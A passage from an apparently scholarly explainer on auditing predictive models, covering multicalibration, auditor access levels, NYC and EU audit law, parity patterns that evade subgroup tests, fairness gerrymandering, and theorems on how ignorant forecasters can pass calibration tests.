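| Oracle | s × q^O(1/ε²) | 10^100 × s |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) | about d^(10^30) |

None of these bounds depends on how complicated the disease is. The first bound is the same as in the regularity lemma.

The predictor is much larger with oracle access than with sample access because of how the procedure assembles it. Each update adds two copies of the failing test to the predictor. A sample-access test needs only the patient's current score, which the predictor has already computed, so each round adds at most about 3s gates. An oracle-access test makes q queries, and each query needs its own copy of the current predictor, so the size grows by a factor of about 2q + 1 per round. For q = 10 and 33 rounds, the size is roughly 5 × 10^43 times s, which is much less than the 10^100 in the table but still too large to build.

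If the tests can read the predictor's code, they may grow with the predictor, which then has to include the larger tests, and so on. If the tests may take time polynomial in the length of the code, each round multiplies the exponent in the bound on the predictor's size by a constant. As with supersimulators, a lookup table would be smaller than this bound for any realistic patient file.

The size of predictor needed to pass depends on how thoroughly the board can read the code. If the board's effort, beyond a fixed amount, grows only with about the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size on the order of s/ε⁴ can pass, which is about 10,000 × s in the example. Giving the board the code therefore only moderately increases what the developer must build. The required size becomes vastly larger when the board can run the predictor many times or analyse all of it in depth.

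### Checking hard answers with easier ones

Dwork and colleagues argue that some of the enormous bound for oracle access is unavoidable, rather than the result of a wasteful construction, assuming that counting cliques is hard. A *clique* is a set of points in a network that are all directly linked to one another. The time needed to count cliques of k points in a network of n points seems to grow like n raised to a power proportional to k.

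We can count larger cliques by counting smaller ones. Suppose four points are all linked to one another. Each point has three neighbours with three links among them, and adding these counts over the four points gives 12. This sum counts each triangle three times, once from each corner, so there are 12/3 = 4 triangles. In general, the number of k-cliques is the number of (k − 1)-cliques among each point's neighbours, summed over all points and divided by k.

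In the proof, each "patient file" is a network together with a level. At level k, the outcome is a bit derived from the number of k-cliques, chosen so that computing the bit is about as hard as counting the cliques. Each level has one test, which checks whether the outcome is correct. The test for the lowest level does its own calculation. Every other test queries the predictor about the next lower level and combines the answers.

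A predictor that passes the lowest test must be right about nearly all of the easiest files. The next test can rely on those answers to check slightly harder files, and so on up to the top. A passing predictor may still be wrong about a few percent of the files, and a test that makes many queries could run into those errors. Each test therefore replaces a question about one network with questions about several random-looking ones, repeats this, and takes the majority answer. In the proof, a passing predictor that is right on at least 94 percent of files at one level must be right on at least 94 percent at the next, so the errors don't build up.

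For networks of 100 points, each test takes on the order of 100³, or a million, steps. A brute-force search for 10-cliques checks about 17 trillion sets of points. Faster methods exist, but if the assumption is right, their running time still grows much faster with k than that of the tests. To pass, the predictor must do nearly as much computation as it takes to find the true outcomes, while each test does only a small fraction of that.

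The theorem covers only very strict audits of an artificial problem. Its tolerance is 1/(100k), and clique counting only becomes interesting at k = 3, so the theorem is only informative when ε is about 0.003 or less, far below the tolerance of 0.1 in the table. There is also a gap between the bounds, because the exponent is on the order of 1/ε² in the upper bound and 1/ε in the lower bound. Dwork and colleagues prove a similar result from a milder assumption, but it requires a much smaller tolerance and outcomes that nobody can generate efficiently.

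Still, the result means that a developer who fails a sample-access audit can't claim that the task was impossible. With oracle access that may be a valid excuse, because there are realities for which no efficient predictor passes even a short list of tests that take little compute.

### Two readings of the results

Dwork and colleagues draw a political conclusion from the difference between sample access and oracle access. They argue that auditors should have query access "at the very least", for instance when courts use risk scores, because querying the predictor allows much stronger tests with the same computing power. The mathematics is better evidence that query access helps than of how much it helps. It proves that some predictors pass every sample-access test that uses a given amount of computation but fail a query test that uses a similar amount. It doesn't show how common such predictors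 are in medicine or criminal justice. A simpler argument for query access is that checks like the one with the patients' ages take little computation and need no theorem to justify them.

Dwork and colleagues note that predictors that pass withstand very powerful scrutiny, even from someone who has the complete code, but can still be incorrect. If whether each patient survived were certain in advance but looked like a coin toss to every efficient observer, the program could be a single instruction to return 0.50. The board could read and understand all of it and still not find that every prediction is off by 0.50.

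Dwork and colleagues reject a stricter standard that would compare the scores directly with the true probabilities. Nobody observes the true probabilities, and when they are all close to 0 or 1, passing a single simple test would require scores that are nearly right for almost everyone. If the outcomes also look random to every efficient observer, no efficient predictor could pass that test.

### Whether more access closes a capability gap

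Access helps most when the developer's advantage is computing power. In the clique example, the board uses the predictor's computation to check answers it could not work out alone. This works because the problem can be broken down into easier versions of itself, and the board can check the easiest version without help. Predicting survival after cancer treatment has no known structure of this kind. Cryptographic results also limit how much a bounded auditor can learn even from a predictor's complete code.

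If the developer's advantage is data, access to the predictor helps the board only with the simulated side of the comparison. With queries, the board can compute the simulated acceptance rate for its files exactly and generate as many simulated outcomes as it wants. It can also apply the hybrid argument to tests that take several patients at once, because it can produce the required mixtures of real and simulated cases itself. But queries produce no real outcomes, so if the board has followed only 20 patients with a rare tumour, it can't learn from the code how many such patients survive.

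The board can discover the developer's private knowledge from the code only if the program uses it. If the program reads a genetic marker that is missing from the board's files, the board can at least learn from the code that the marker exists, and ask for it. If the developer knows about the marker but left it out, the board can't discover this from queries or code and needs better files. Dwork and colleagues extend their procedure to files that gain new information over time and show that the same limit on total progress applies, so new information can force significant corrections only a limited number of times.

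Access therefore narrows some gaps, but it can't make up for missing outcomes or missing columns. A legal right to inspect a model should come with a right to data about the people it affects.

### Access under two laws

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, applies to automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or assess employees for promotion. Employers must select an independent auditor to carry out a bias audit every year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, and must post a summary of the results on their websites, according to Hogan Lovells' *United States of America*. Neither duty by itself entitles the auditor to query the tool or read its code. Job candidates and researchers who rely on the public summary have less information than the medical board has even with no access to its predictor, because the board at least sees individual files and outcomes.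 Employers also have some influence over how thorough the audit is, because they select the auditor.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. If that is right, the agency was missing problems that another public body could find, and deeper access to the tools would not have been the first priority. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the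 agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority much deeper access, but to different systems: general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Under the current text of *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and may fine a provider that refuses. It has had enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026, so there is little practice yet to compare with New York's.

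The European Commission set out the detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The access the Commission requests must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It may include the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it, and may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have.

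A programming interface to a general-purpose model gives what the medical example calls oracle access, and the model's source code and weights together give code access. The comparison is loose, because a general-purpose model doesn't assign probabilities to a single yes-or-no outcome, and the theorems about survival predictors don't apply to it directly.

The four levels don't cover the risk that a board will reveal its tests by querying a program on the developer's own computers. The developer can then adjust the next version to pass them. To reduce this risk, the regulation allows the Commission to require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation.

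New York requires an annual audit of hiring tools by an auditor the employer selects, but doesn't guarantee how deep the audit will be. In the EU, the Commission decides case by case whether to evaluate a general-purpose model, so some models may never be evaluated. When it does evaluate one, the evaluation can be very deep, and the Commission may appoint independent experts, taking into account any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

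## A lender's score and a group that no test can find

An auditor who inspects a predictor, even by reading its code, learns little about a pattern the predictor leaves out. A constructed example shows how large such a pattern can be.

Suppose a lender's files record ten yes/no features for each applicant. Each feature is "yes" for half the applicants, and the features are independent of one another. Four of them are whether the applicant rents, gets paid weekly, owns a car and applied online. The probability of repayment depends only on the *parity* of the number of yeses among these four, which is whether that number is even or odd. Applicants with an even number repay with probability 0.8, and those with an odd number repay with probability 0.2.

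The auditor tests all 1,160 groups defined by the values of one, two or three features, such as "rents and does not own a car". The group in the last row of the table is outside this class.

| Features fixed | Groups | Share of applicants in each | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 180 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 960 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 1/16 | 0.8 or 0.2 in 16 groups, 0.5 in the rest |

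Among renters who get paid weekly and own a car, those who applied online have four yeses and repay at a rate of 0.8, while the rest have three and repay at 0.2. The two subgroups are the same size, so the whole group repays at 0.5. The same is true of all 1,160 groups, because fixing three features leaves at least one of the four free, and that feature splits the group equally between even and odd numbers of yeses.

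A flat score of 0.5 therefore passes multicalibration with zero error, although it is 0.3 too low for half the applicants and 0.3 too high for the other half. The test that would expose it accepts applicants with even parity who repaid and applicants with odd parity who defaulted. It accepts 80 percent of real outcomes and 50 percent of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.30.

The score's mean squared error doesn't reveal the missing pattern either. The error is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from unpredictable chance and 0.09 from the missing pattern. Gopalan and Hu point out that a large error can mean that outcomes are random or that they follow a pattern too complex for the models under consideration, and that minimizing the error doesn't distinguish the two.

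A pure parity is a worst case, since most real patterns also affect repayment rates in groups defined by fewer answers. If applicants with four yeses repaid at 0.8 and everyone else at 0.5, the renters with weekly pay and a car would repay at 0.65, against an average of about 0.52, and the auditor's existing tests would detect the difference.

### Invented and omitted signal

In the reverse example, everyone repays with probability 0.5, but the lender gives a score of 0.8 to applicants with even parity and 0.2 to the rest.

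| Signal | True rate, even / odd | Score, even / odd | Multiaccuracy | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Invented | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | Passes | Fails by 0.3 |

The invented signal passes multiaccuracy because the average score in each of the 1,160 groups is 0.5, which is also the repayment rate. It fails calibration even in the population as a whole, because applicants with a score of 0.8 repay at a rate of 0.5.

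Both scores are wrong by 0.3 for every applicant, but the auditor can catch the invented signal without knowing anything about parity. Sorting applicants by that score separates even from odd, and counting repayments in each group then reveals the error. Sorting by the flat score separates nobody, and querying it or reading its code wouldn't help, as with the survival program that always returned 0.50. An auditor with access to the scores can therefore detect signal that the lender made up, but not signal that the lender left out in a way the class of tests can't express.

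A lender can't safely understate the signal, either. If it gave scores of 0.6 and 0.4 where the true rates are 0.8 and 0.2, the applicants with 0.6 would repay at 0.8 and the score would fail. But the lender can use the signal for some applicants and ignore it for others.

### What the lender can do with 1,000 applicants

Suppose the lender knows about the parity and the auditor doesn't. One of the six irrelevant features is whether an applicant lives in the north or the south. The lender uses the parity to score northerners and gives every southerner 0.5. Of 1,000 applicants, we would expect:

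| Applicants | Number | Score | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, even | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |
| North, odd | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| South, even | 250 | 0.5 | 200 |
| South, odd | 250 | 0.5 | 50 |

This score is also perfectly multicalibrated for all 1,160 groups, and its average is 0.5 in both regions. If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.7, it lends to 250 northerners and no southerners, although 250 southerners are equally good borrowers.

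The lender could instead give everyone 0.5 and use that score to justify a high price. If a default loses the whole loan, breaking even takes 100 percent interest at a repayment rate of 0.5, but only 25 percent at 0.8. The lender charges 100 percent and quietly approves only the 500 applicants with even parity. On loans of $100 it pays out $50,000 and collects 400 × $200 = $80,000. Lending to 500 random applicants on the same terms would only break even. (This keeps the assumption that the interest rate doesn't affect repayment.)

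The lender approves half of each of the 1,160 groups, so comparing approval rates shows no difference. But here the lender's decisions depart from its score and encode the parity. An auditor who adds the approvals to the files will find that approved applicants have a score of 0.5 but repay at a rate of 0.8.

### What a wider class costs

Testing every group that fixes four features adds 3,360 tests, for a total of 4,520. Sixteen of the new groups fix the right four features. With 1,000 past loans, each of these has about 62 members, and in a group with even parity about 50 of them would have repaid, where the flat score predicts 31. Chance would produce a gap that large in at least one of the 4,520 groups only about 1 percent of the time. As with the invoice test, the tolerance also has to be set for groups this small, because the advantage here is only about 0.019.

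If repayment depended on the parity of five features, the wider class would miss that too. With only ten features, the auditor can keep widening the class until it includes all 59,048 groups. With 100 features, about 1.8 × 10^16 groups fix exactly ten. At a billion groups per second, checking each of these once would take about 200 days, and checking those that fix eleven would take about nine years.

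The number of groups has much less effect on the amount of data needed. This is true even in the demanding setting of *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), where a forecaster makes predictions one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. Increasing the number of groups from 1,160 to 1.8 × 10^16 multiplies the best known error bound in that setting by only about 2.3.

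That bound is for total error, though, and small groups also need more data because few applicants fall in each one. A group that fixes ten features contains about one applicant in 1,000, so the auditor would need roughly a million past loans to detect an error of 0.3 reliably in all such groups. A test of a ten-feature parity uses every applicant, so about 800 loans would be enough to check all 17 trillion such parities. An auditor who suspects parities and has enough computing time should therefore test them directly rather than through small groups.

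### Learning parity with noise

Finding a parity from examples is easy when there is no noise. Suppose even parity guaranteed repayment and odd parity guaranteed default. Each past loan would then give an equation about which features count. With 100 features, slightly more than 100 loans would usually be enough to identify the ones that count by Gaussian elimination.

Noise ruins this method because elimination adds equations together, and their errors accumulate. In the lender's example, 20 percent of outcomes go against the parity, so the sum of ten equations is correct only 50.3 percent of the time.

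The remaining obvious method is to try every possible parity. The correct one agrees with about 80 percent of outcomes, and any other with about 50 percent. With 100 features, about 1,700 loans are enough to identify the correct one, but there are 2^100 candidates. At a trillion candidates per second, trying them all would take about 40 billion years. Faster methods exist, but for parities that may involve any number of features, the running time of the best known ones still grows almost exponentially with the number of features. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but cryptographers are confident enough in the difficulty of this problem, called *learning parity with noise*, to base encryption schemes on it.

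Checking a parity is easier than finding one. Someone who learns which features count can confirm it with about 50 loans, and can then compute any applicant's true rate by counting the yeses among those features. The lender therefore doesn't need much more computing power than the auditor in daily use. It could have learned the features from someone who knows the pattern, or from one large computation in the past.

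A group defined by a short parity is easier to find. There are only about 3.9 million ways to choose four features out of 100, and an ordinary computer can check them all.

### Auditing as a learning problem

The same difficulty arises for classes other than parities. In *weak agnostic learning*, a learner gets labelled examples and a promise that some rule in a given class predicts the labels noticeably better than guessing. The learner must find a rule that does at least somewhat better than guessing. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit perfectly.

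Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that looking for a miscalibrated group is a task of this kind. They label each person by how far the outcome differs from the score, so that membership in a group with wrong scores correlates with the labels. A weak agnostic learner can then find a correction to the scores, though not necessarily the group itself. Conversely, they prove that any efficient method for learning multicalibrated predictors would give an efficient weak agnostic learner for the same class.

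*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar equivalence for audits of yes/no decisions. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, but 70 percent of a group that makes up a quarter of them. Predicting "approved" for everyone in the group and "refused" for everyone else is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A method for finding rules that beat guessing therefore also finds unequally treated groups, and the reverse is also true. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves such an equivalence for calibration tests on predictors with more than two possible outcomes, and adds that auditing gets harder as the family of tests grows or the permitted error shrinks.

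Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes, so Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always audit efficiently for groups defined by a combination of yes/no attributes or by a weighted sum of attributes. But the equivalence between auditing and agnostic learning holds separately for each dataset, so if an ordinary learning method works well on the data at hand, it can also audit that data.

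How reassuring this is depends on who produces the pattern. In an audit of scores, the pattern is in the repayments, and a lender can exploit a parity that already exists there but can't create one. In an audit of decisions, the lender chooses the approvals, so it could easily produce the worst case deliberately by approving people according to a long parity combined with some noise, even though such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident.

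### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues give the smallest example of such a choice. A classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women and no white men. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*. The rule is a parity of two features, and a test that fixes both features detects it immediately.

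Their 2017 experiment used records of 1,994 American communities to predict which 30 percent had the most violent crime. Always predicting "low crime" would therefore give an error of 0.30. The protected groups were all those that a weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly about race, could define. In each round of a repeated game, a learner proposed a classifier, an auditor looked for the group whose false positive rate differed most from the average, and the learner then took a penalty for that group into account.

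Unfairness here is the gap in false positive rates, multiplied by the share of all communities that were in the group and had low crime. At one extreme, the game produced classifiers with an error of 0.21 and no unfairness that the auditor could find. At the other, the error was 0.12 and the unfairness 0.025, which could be a gap of 10 percentage points for a group whose low-crime communities make up a quarter of the total. The auditor used linear regression as a shortcut, so it may have missed some unfairness.

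The experiment did not show whether gerrymandering happens when nobody intends it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using four datasets of 396 to 2,053 records each. They trained classifiers to have equal false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then looked at subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. The classifiers often still treated some of these subgroups substantially worse. So a short list of single-attribute tests can give a misleading pass even when the developer isn't trying to cheat.

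In both studies, the researchers trained and measured the classifiers on the same records. The results show what the method achieved for those records, but they are weak evidence of how fair the classifiers would be for new people.

### Searching for a model that passes

A predictor can also pass by chance on the audit sample, and a lender can search for one that does. Suppose repayment is a fair coin toss for everyone, and the auditor has a sample of 100 past loans, of which 50 were repaid. The lender gives a random half of the sample a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. If the auditor permits an error of 0.1 at each score, the lender passes when at least 35 of the 50 people scored 0.8 repaid.

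A random split achieves this about 6 times in 100,000. A lender with a copy of the sample can therefore try 100,000 ways of splitting applicants and submit one of the about six that pass. For new applicants, every score will be wrong by 0.3. Calibration tests normally expose invented signal like this, but the lender has picked a split that matches the noise in the sample.

With 1,000 loans, a random split would almost never pass. But a lender who has the sample can pass by having its program memorize who repaid.

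Kearns and colleagues prove how much data is enough to protect against this kind of search. The sample has to grow with the flexibility of both the lender's models and the auditor's groups. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For the linear rules in the crime experiment, the VC dimension is 123 for the models and 19 for the groups. A guarantee that covers every model the lender might choose therefore takes about seven times as much data as one for a single model fixed in advance. For a large neural network, the same bound can require more data than any auditor has.

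Fresh outcomes make memorizing useless, but a lender that can keep trying may still pass by chance. If each of 20 independent audits has a 95 percent chance of rejecting a model, the model has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. The auditor has to count the attempts and apply a stricter standard as they accumulate.

Auditors who run many tests also risk finding violations that aren't real. If each of 4,520 tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a perfect predictor will fail about 226 of them. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure that reduces this risk by using one sample to propose groups and another to decide which proposed group has the worst violation. More outcomes also help, but slowly. Simulations in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) confirm that the error in a measured violation shrinks in inverse proportion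 to the square root of the sample size.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

An auditor can also widen the class by using a learning algorithm to look for groups, instead of writing a longer list. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models. The user names features instead of groups. The algorithm fits small decision trees that predict outcomes from these features and the current score, corrects the score, and repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling.

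They compared the method with others on 11 public datasets. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error, which they define by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group.

| Method | Large automatic set of groups | Fewer than 15 named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees on the named groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| The original 2017 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
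| Isotonic regression, no groups | 9.6% | 16% |

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did much better on the groups it was given than on the others. On the large set, it increased the error in four of the 11 datasets. The theory predicts this, but the size of the difference is striking.

In Meta's tests on live systems, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. On another platform, it improved log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, for 88.7 percent of 120 models. But for the worst-affected tenth of these models, overall calibration error rose by at least 7.6 percent. In a later round with 65 models, it rose by at least 26 percent for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the cases from the 120-model round and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers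 had set up the training and test data.

These results are weaker evidence about groups than they may appear. Most of the researchers work for Meta, and the live tests measured accuracy and overall calibration, not calibration within groups. Platt scaling can also be easy to beat. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that, in one test on US census survey data, Platt scaling raised a model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.406, while isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve, lowered it to 0.032.

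A model that is accurate overall still needs to be tested on groups. In simulations by Ye and Li, a random forest was often more accurate than a linear model but had larger average errors within groups. They also found that correcting groups for too long can increase overall error, so it matters to stop early. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had proved that multicalibration is possible with almost no loss of accuracy, but their result concerns the best predictor available, which an algorithm with limited data may not find.

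Sometimes the auditor's files don't record group membership. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies what happens when the auditor has to guess it from other data. It proves that calibrating a predictor on the guessed groups lowers an upper bound on the worst violation in the real groups, and illustrates this with census records and chest X-rays.

The lender's parity would still be hard to find with a learned class of tests. Decision-tree algorithms usually split on one feature at a time, choosing the split that gives the largest immediate improvement. With a parity of four features, the first three splits don't help at all, so a tree finds the pattern only if it picks three of the four features by chance. Three features picked at random out of ten all belong to the parity about once in 30 tries, so an algorithm that builds hundreds of trees may well find it.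 With 100 features, this happens about once in 40,000 tries.

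## A forecaster who knows nothing and passes the tests

A forecaster can pass a test without knowing anything, unlike the lender in the last case, who knew about a pattern and left it out of the score. Suppose a tester hires someone to announce each evening the probability of rain tomorrow. The tester must decide from the record of forecasts and weather whether the forecaster is an expert who knows the true probabilities or an ignorant person who only wants to pass. The forecaster knows the test beforehand and so moves last, like a developer who faces announced tests.

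A simple test requires the average forecast to be close to the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a rule that always passes this test in the long run. The forecaster adds up all forecasts so far and subtracts the number of rainy days. The next forecast is 1 if the result is negative, 0 if it is positive, and 0.5 if it is zero.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Sum of forecasts minus rainy days |
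|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Rain | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Rain | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Dry | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | Rain | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | Dry | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | Dry | +0.5 |

The last column stays within 0.5 of zero, whatever the weather, so after 100 days the average forecast is within 0.005 of the share of rainy days. But it rained on only one of the three days with a forecast of 1, and on one of the two days with a forecast of 0, so this forecaster would fail a calibration test.

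### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the calibration test. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), many journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

The forecaster has to randomize, because every fixed rule fails on some sequence. The statistician Philip Dawid showed this with the sequence where it rains whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. Anyone who knows the rule can write out this sequence in advance, so the rule can fail even if the weather doesn't react to the forecasts.

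Under one randomized rule, the forecaster announces multiples of 10 percent, and each forecast counts as correct if the share of rainy days is within 5 points of it on the days it was announced. Suppose it rained on 67 of the 100 days with a forecast of 60 percent, and on 61 of the 100 days with a forecast of 70 percent. The limit is 65 rainy days in both cases, so the first record has 2 too many and the second has 4 too few. The forecaster now announces 60 percent with probability 2/3 and 70 percent with probability 1/3.

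| Tomorrow | Error at 60%, if announced | Error at 70%, if announced | Expected change in the sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 → 2.35 | 4 → 3.65 | +0.12 |
| Dry | 2 → 1.35 | 4 → 4.65 | +0.42 |

If some forecast has no error, the forecaster announces that one. Otherwise, there is always a neighbouring pair of forecasts where it has rained too often at the lower one and too rarely at the higher one, because it can't rain too rarely at 0 percent or too often at 100 percent. The forecaster chooses between the two at random, with probabilities set so that the expected damage and the expected repair almost cancel out, whether it rains or not.

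The expected sum of squared errors therefore grows by less than 1 per day. After 10,000 days, the errors at the 11 possible forecasts add up to at most about 330 days on average, or 3 percent of the record. The rule uses a little arithmetic each day and no meteorology, but it must see each day's weather before making the next forecast.

Hart proves that some strategy guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days. This bound is 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.01 after a million.

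### Sandroni's theorem

Alvaro Sandroni proved that replacing calibration with a better test does not solve the problem if the new test has a fixed deadline and treats experts fairly. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) states the theorem for tests that give a verdict after n days. Suppose an expert who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomized strategy passes with probability 1 − ε on every possible sequence of weather.

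The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the weather and may randomize. The forecaster's payoff is the probability of passing. Whatever strategy Nature chooses, a forecaster who knew it could announce the true probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε.

Having a good reply to each of Nature's strategies doesn't usually mean that the forecaster has one strategy that is good against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has a reply that beats it, but no move beats all three. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that a player in a finite game does have such a strategy if the player has a good reply to every randomized strategy and may also randomize. Both conditions hold here, once the forecaster rounds the forecasts to make the game finite. The forecaster therefore has a single strategy that works against everything Nature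 can do, including any particular sequence of weather. The proof doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

If experts and ignorant forecasters both pass 95 percent of the time, a pass is no evidence either way. A tester who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the forecaster was an expert should still think so after the pass.

Penalties don't separate experts from ignorant forecasters. Suppose the tester pays a reward worth 10 in advance and imposes a penalty worth 100 for failing. With a 5 percent chance of failure, an expert expects to gain 5, and so does an ignorant forecaster who uses the strategy. Olszewski and Sandroni prove in general that if experts accept such a contract, ignorant forecasters will too, even if the ignorant forecasters judge the contract by its worst case.

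### Ways around the theorem

The tester could keep the test secret, since Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy passes every test of this kind. But the tester must also hide the probabilities of picking each test, because a forecaster who knows only those can still pass.

The tester could also require the forecaster to supply a full theory at the start, giving the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never occur. For 30 days, that is about 1.07 billion forecasts, although a program could compute them on demand. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) starts from a fixed list of weather sequences. Its test rejects a theory if the actual weather follows a listed sequence for a long time and then departs from it. For each theory, that time is long enough that the theory gives all such departures together a tiny probability, so the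 test almost never rejects the true theory. But any random choice among theories fails on some sequences.

This test can eventually reject a forecaster, but it can never declare a pass. The same paper proves that an ignorant forecaster can fool any test that accepts within a finite time, even one that uses the whole theory. The test also gives little protection, because if the tester names any finite list of processes that might govern the weather, an ignorant forecaster can be almost certain of passing under all of them.

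Assumptions about the weather can help too. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows what goes wrong without them. Suppose a forecaster passes if their theory gave the actual weather a higher probability than a fair coin would. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it probability 0, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This theory passes unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the forecaster has a 99.9 percent chance of passing.

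If the tester assumes that tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather, this theory isn't allowed. Pomatto proves that a test can then separate experts from ignorant forecasters. The test compares each theory with the predictions of an imaginary observer who is unsure which process of this type is correct. An ignorant forecaster would like to copy the observer, but the observer's predictions change as the record grows, which breaks the assumption, so the forecaster has to guess a single process.

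If the assumption is wrong, the tester may reject a real expert. Olszewski and Sandroni also point out that a tester who knew the weather followed such a simple process could estimate it from the data and wouldn't need an expert. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) assumes instead that the order of rainy and dry days doesn't affect a record's probability. Even then, an ignorant forecaster can fool every finite test that passes true experts, and a reliable test is possible only with an infinite record.

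Finally, the tester could compare several forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed favouring whichever of two gave the actual weather the higher probability. Suppose one always announces 0.9 or 0.1 and the other always announces 0.5. If the weather goes the way the first thought likely on nine of ten days, the first gave the ten-day record a probability about 40 times higher than the second did, even if both are calibrated. But the method assumes that at least one forecaster is informed, and it may still favour one when neither is.

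The two forecasters must also report at the same time. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart prove that someone who hears another person's forecasts first can guarantee a lower average squared error, by an amount equal to the other's calibration error.

### A test that is hard to fool

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computing time. Fortnow and Vohra exploit this with a test that treats the weather record as a string of bits. The string begins with a number and may continue with its prime factors. For 8,051, the correct continuation is 97 and 83. The test fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave them a probability below ε.

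A true expert rarely fails, because outcomes with a true probability below ε rarely happen. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing continuations at random from the forecasts, which takes about 20 tries if ε is 0.05. This would contradict the assumption that factoring is hard. The tester, by contrast, only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

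Their strongest test replaces the factors with an *interactive proof*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power convinces a much weaker verifier by answering random questions. Every problem in *PSPACE* has such a proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and it includes factoring and all the problems in NP.

The record now contains a claim of length n, followed by alternating answers and questions. A forecaster fails if the answers convince the verifier, the forecaster gave each question only a tiny probability, and it gave the answers a combined probability of at most 1/n. Apart from rare unlucky questions, only one set of answers can convince the verifier, so a true expert fails with probability of about 1/n at most. To pass on every such record, an ignorant forecaster must give the convincing answers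 a probability of more than 1/n. Drawing answers from its forecasts would then produce a working prover after about n tries. The forecaster could therefore solve any problem in PSPACE, although the test runs in time proportional to the length of the record.

Fortnow and Vohra suggest that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. That seems too strong, because their result covers tests designed to be hard to fool, and fooling the calibration test takes almost no computation.

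The factoring test also fails some people who know the process perfectly. Suppose a machine picks two large primes at random and prints their product, followed by the primes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works but can't factor the product will give the right primes a tiny probability and fail.

### When the forecaster gets more computing power

The protection disappears if the forecaster has unlimited computing power, because Sandroni's theorem then applies in full. The tester can use longer problems against a forecaster who merely has faster machines. If the best method were to try every combination of bits, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about 10 more bits, and checking 10 more bits takes the tester little extra computation.

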